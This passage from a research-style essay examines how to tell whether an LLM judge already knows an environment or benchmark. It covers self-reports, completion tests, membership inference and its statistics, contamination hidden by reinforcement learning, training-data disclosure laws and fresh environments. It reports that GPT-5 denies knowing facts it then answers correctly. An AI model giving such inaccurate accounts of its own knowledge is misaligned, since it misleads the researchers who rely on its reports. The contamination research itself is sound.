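When GPT-5 claims to know a fact, that is good evidence that it does, but the same claim from Qwen3 8B is almost no evidence. GPT-5's denials are poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct value, 55.51, as its guess.

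GPT-5's correct answers about facts it denied knowing are hard to explain as skilful guessing. It was right on 75% of these facts up to the date its measured knowledge ended, but on only 33% after that date, though guessing should have worked about equally well in both periods.

Telling the model to ignore its prior knowledge doesn't help much either. When GPT-5 was told to answer as if it were the month before each event, the share of answers it reported as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Telling a judge to ignore its knowledge of NetHack might similarly change how it explains its labels but not the labels themselves.

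The check that Klissarov and colleagues made before they built Motif could therefore only confirm that Llama 2 had knowledge of NetHack. If the model's reply had denied any knowledge of the game, they could not have concluded that it had none.

### Completing a text from memory

In a completion test, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a text and compares its continuation with the real one, so the result doesn't depend on the model's statements about its own knowledge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version that collects many continuations and measures how closely they match the original. This version needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models.

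A match is convincing if the text is long and hard to guess, as it was when Qwen reproduced the missing parts of MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't prove that a particular file was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models can exactly complete texts that don't count as training data when membership is defined by shared runs of words. This distinction hardly matters for a judge, because one that can reproduce a benchmark's answers has prior knowledge of them, whatever the source.

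A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried a completion test on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. The test distinguished texts in the training data from other texts no better than chance. A model can learn what a guide recommends without being able to reproduce its text.

Some judges can't be tested this way because they write no text. Jev, a commercial model, only chooses options, scores answers against a rubric or gives the probability that a statement is true. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 94.3% on the calculation-heavy subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 91.3% on the others. Two open models scored lower on the calculation-heavy subjects than on the others, as one would expect of models that answer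 without writing out the steps.

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev for memorisation in two ways. Moving every answer option to a different letter left its accuracy at 94.3%, so it hadn't memorised the letters. Hiding the questions lowered its accuracy to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it couldn't recognise the answers from the options alone. It could still have memorised whole questions with their answers. They consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation, but say they can't confirm it without the training data. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, but they leave that to future work.

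### How membership inference works

Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods start from the probability that the model gives to each successive piece of the text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been in the training data. The researcher combines the probabilities into a score and flags any text that scores above a threshold.

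Some texts that are new to the model also score highly because they are easy to predict, such as a page that repeats one sentence. One simple correction, called Zlib after a file-compression program, divides the model's total prediction error by the size of the compressed text. Repetitive text compresses well, so this reduces its advantage. Methods like this need the model's probabilities for a text the researcher chooses, which providers of closed models may not reveal.

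Suppose a test flags 60% of seen texts and 50% of unseen ones, and a researcher thinks it equally likely that the judge has or hasn't seen a certain NetHack guide. If the test flags the guide, the probability that the judge saw it becomes:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.545

If the test flags the guide, the researcher's estimate rises from 50% to about 55%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%. Neither result would justify changing the estimate much.

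However, many weak results can be combined. If the judge saw all 500 questions of a benchmark, the same test should flag about 300 of them, compared with 250 if it saw none. Chance would usually move the count by only about 11 in either direction, so a count of 300 would be strong evidence that the judge had seen questions from the benchmark.

The evidence weakens quickly if the judge saw only part of the benchmark. With 50 of the 500 questions seen, the expected count is 255, which nobody could distinguish from 250. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

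number of questions = (2.486 / (fraction seen × e))²

Here e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen texts, divided by the standard deviation for unseen texts. In the example, each text scores 1 if flagged and 0 if not, so e is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. The test needs about 155 questions if the judge saw all of them, but about 15,500 if it saw a tenth of them. With 500 questions, it reaches an 80% chance of success only if the judge saw at least 56% of them.

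A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless it states how much contamination the test could have detected. The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues tried it on real models, its predictions for small samples failed in all nine settings that had passed the validity checks.

### Why the unseen texts have to be comparable

The calculation above assumes that the test flags 50% of texts that were not in the training data. To measure that rate, a researcher needs texts that were definitely not in the training data and that resemble the suspected ones in every other way. If the benchmark's questions were slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts, the test might flag 60% of the questions even if none were in the training data.

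Early evaluations often used old web pages as the seen texts and recent ones as the unseen texts. A program could then do well by using dates and new words to tell them apart. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, which use the texts but not the model, did far better than the published tests. It instead uses models whose developers saved copies during training and published the order of the data. Text used in training just before a copy was saved counts as seen, and text used just after counts as unseen. Both come from the same data mixture.

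Shi and colleagues took nine kinds of text from OLMo 2's three training stages and matched them with unseen texts from the same sources, with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A blind program could no longer tell the two groups apart. They then ran 18 membership tests and measured each one's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

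The best tests, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, reached an AUC of 0.68. Results changed unpredictably when the texts were no longer matched. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of a plain probability test rose by 0.29, while Zlib's fell by 0.31.

One important exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, on which the better tests averaged 0.88. On the largest OLMo 2 model, the five best averaged 0.97 on these questions. The score for ordinary web pages about maths was only 0.57. A membership test may therefore work for a collection of maths questions in a fixed format but fail for a game guide.

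Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, examined methods that use a whole dataset to test whether a model trained on it. Across 25 models and three methods, only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method, which compares the suspected dataset with an unseen one, was right in 28 of 32 cases when the researchers had closely comparable unseen text. But it wrongly reported that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. The comparison texts were the test questions of the same benchmarks, which may differ slightly from the training questions in difficulty or style, so even questions from one benchmark can be too different for a fair test.

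### Reinforcement learning can hide the signs

Many judges are now reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and have been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can hide earlier contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's answers, in some runs including answers to half the questions from six benchmarks. Then they gave it reinforcement learning on other questions. The table shows the AUC of a simple probability test for distinguishing the leaked half of the benchmark questions from the other half.

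| Imitation stage | Reinforcement learning | Average benchmark score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked questions | None | 38.4% | – |
| No leaked questions | On other questions | 40.5% | – |
| Leaked questions | None | 47.2% | 0.75 |
| Leaked questions | On other questions | 45.6% | 0.61 |

Reinforcement learning removed more than half of the test's advantage over chance, but the contaminated model stayed about five points ahead of the clean one. With more training, the simple tests fell almost to chance.

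Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far one step of training can raise a probability. They argue that clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on the leaked ones, and the tests depend on a difference between the two. Without clipping, the AUC stayed at 0.73.

Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. When the researchers trained an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model on worked solutions to benchmark questions, its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most detection methods performed close to chance. The training had raised the model's confidence on similar unseen questions as well as on the leaked ones, so confidence no longer distinguished the two.

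Benchmark questions can also enter training through reinforcement learning, when a developer rewards the model for solving them. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared this with imitation, with equal exposure to MATH-500, and found that reinforcement learning left a far weaker trace. This is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text.

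Several new detectors look for other traces. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Self-Critique. The model solves a problem, then reads its own solution and has to find a different one. At each step of both solutions, the researcher records how uncertain the model was about what to write next. If the two records are very similar, the model may be stuck on a solution path that was rewarded in training. In the paper's experiments, Self-Critique worked clearly better than older methods, which were close to chance. But when Shi and colleagues tried it on OLMo 2, its average AUC was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

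*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also looks for reasoning that has become too uniform. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measures how the model's internal activity changes when key information in a problem is blanked out or the problem is reworded. The method reached an AUC of 0.80 on one of three models. However, the 30 seen problems came from that model's training set and the 30 unseen ones from the 2026 AIME competition, so differences between the two sources could explain part of the result. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed judges.

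### Knowledge without a copy

Membership inference tests for one text at a time, but a judge can learn the facts that affect its labels from many texts. Suppose a perfect membership test showed that a judge had never seen the main NetHack wiki. The judge could still have learned from a forum post, a player's diary, a translated guide or a comment in the game's code that a guard's footsteps mean there is a vault on the level.

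*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes how near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. A text that was never in the data may overlap heavily with one that was, and a lightly reworded copy keeps the original's information without matching it exactly. Even in the unseen texts of *OLMo-Detect*, an average of about 5% of the runs of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) also appear in the training data.

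Paraphrases are also harder to detect than exact copies. Shihab and colleagues added reading-comprehension questions to a small model's training data, sometimes word for word and sometimes reworded with the same answer, and the exact copies left a stronger trace. A judge could therefore learn a benchmark's answers from discussions of it, which would leave less evidence than training on the original file. The same problem affects SWE-bench, because a project's release notes may explain a fix without containing the patch.

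### What the disclosure laws require

The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content used for training. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, this requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline" for what these summaries contain.

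California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation about their training data, and requires it again before each new release or substantial modification. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include "a high-level summary of the datasets" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*).

A developer's summary of its training data could reveal that it used a particular named dataset, but is unlikely to show that a benchmark was absent. The developer can truthfully report using a large collection of web pages without listing them, and any of those pages might contain a copy of the benchmark or a guide to the game.

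Even if a Californian summary listed a benchmark, the model might not have learned from it. The law's definition of training includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning", according to a note in the National Law Review, so the developer might have listed the benchmark only because it tested the finished model on it.

### Judges with searchable training data

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing a judge whose training data are public. Shi and colleagues chose OLMo 2 because it and OLMo 3 were the only open models they found with complete data for all three stages of training. Infini-gram, a search system, can count how often any sequence of words occurs in those data. OLMoTrace, a related tool, finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word.

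It makes sense to search for a game's distinctive names as well as whole sentences. A paraphrased NetHack guide won't match the original's sentences, but it will almost certainly mention the Amulet of Yendor. If a search for the names finds nothing, the judge's training data probably contain nothing about the game, at least in that language. If the search finds a guide, the researcher still has to test the labels.

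The main drawback of requiring open training data is that it limits the choice of judge. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters, and a closed model may give better labels for reasons unrelated to memory. Indexing the data also takes a lot of storage and computing if nobody has already done it. For a famous game, the search will probably just confirm that the training data include text about it. To get a judge that wasn't trained on that text, researchers would have to remove it and retrain the model.

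### Models trained only on older text

Another option is a model trained only on text from before a certain date. If the dates on those texts are right, the model can't have been trained on information about a later game. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, with cut-offs between 2014 and 2022. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and often chose the first option whatever the question was, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after the cut-offs, about what guessing would give.

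Models this weak would make poor judges, and their bad labels would be hard to interpret for the same reason FLAN-T5's would have been. A larger model would be more useful, but somebody would have to train it from scratch on less text. The method is also impractical for old environments. NetHack dates from 1987, so a judge trained only on earlier text would have to learn English without any text from the web.

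### New and private environments

Creating a new environment is often easier than finding a judge with no prior knowledge of an existing one. Tao and colleagues generated fresh logic puzzles for part of their study, so any sign of earlier exposure had to come from the training they ran themselves. Researchers could do the same for a judge by writing a program that generates small dungeon games, each with its own monsters, objects and rules. They would include the rules in the judge's prompt and use the game's own record of success to check whether the trained agent had learned to play.

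If the program only changes names and maps, the judge can still use what it knows about NetHack, as it could in any dungeon game. If it changes the rules too much, common sense stops helping, and the test instead measures how well the judge reads instructions. Someone also has to check that the games can be solved and that their scores reward what the designers intended. The results can be compared with those from a famous game only if the new games are similarly difficult, which is hard to arrange.

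As with Eureka's benchmarks, a new environment stops being new once researchers publish it, so each generation of judges needs new games. Publishing only the program that generates the games slows this down, because it can produce rules that no model has been trained on. A model could still learn what kinds of rules the program tends to produce.

Keeping the environment private keeps it out of training data for longer, and a company's unpublished code or internal software may already be suitable. But other researchers can't check the results without access to the environment. If the judge is a closed model, the researcher also has to send descriptions of the environment to the provider with every request for a label, so they need an assurance that the provider won't train on them.
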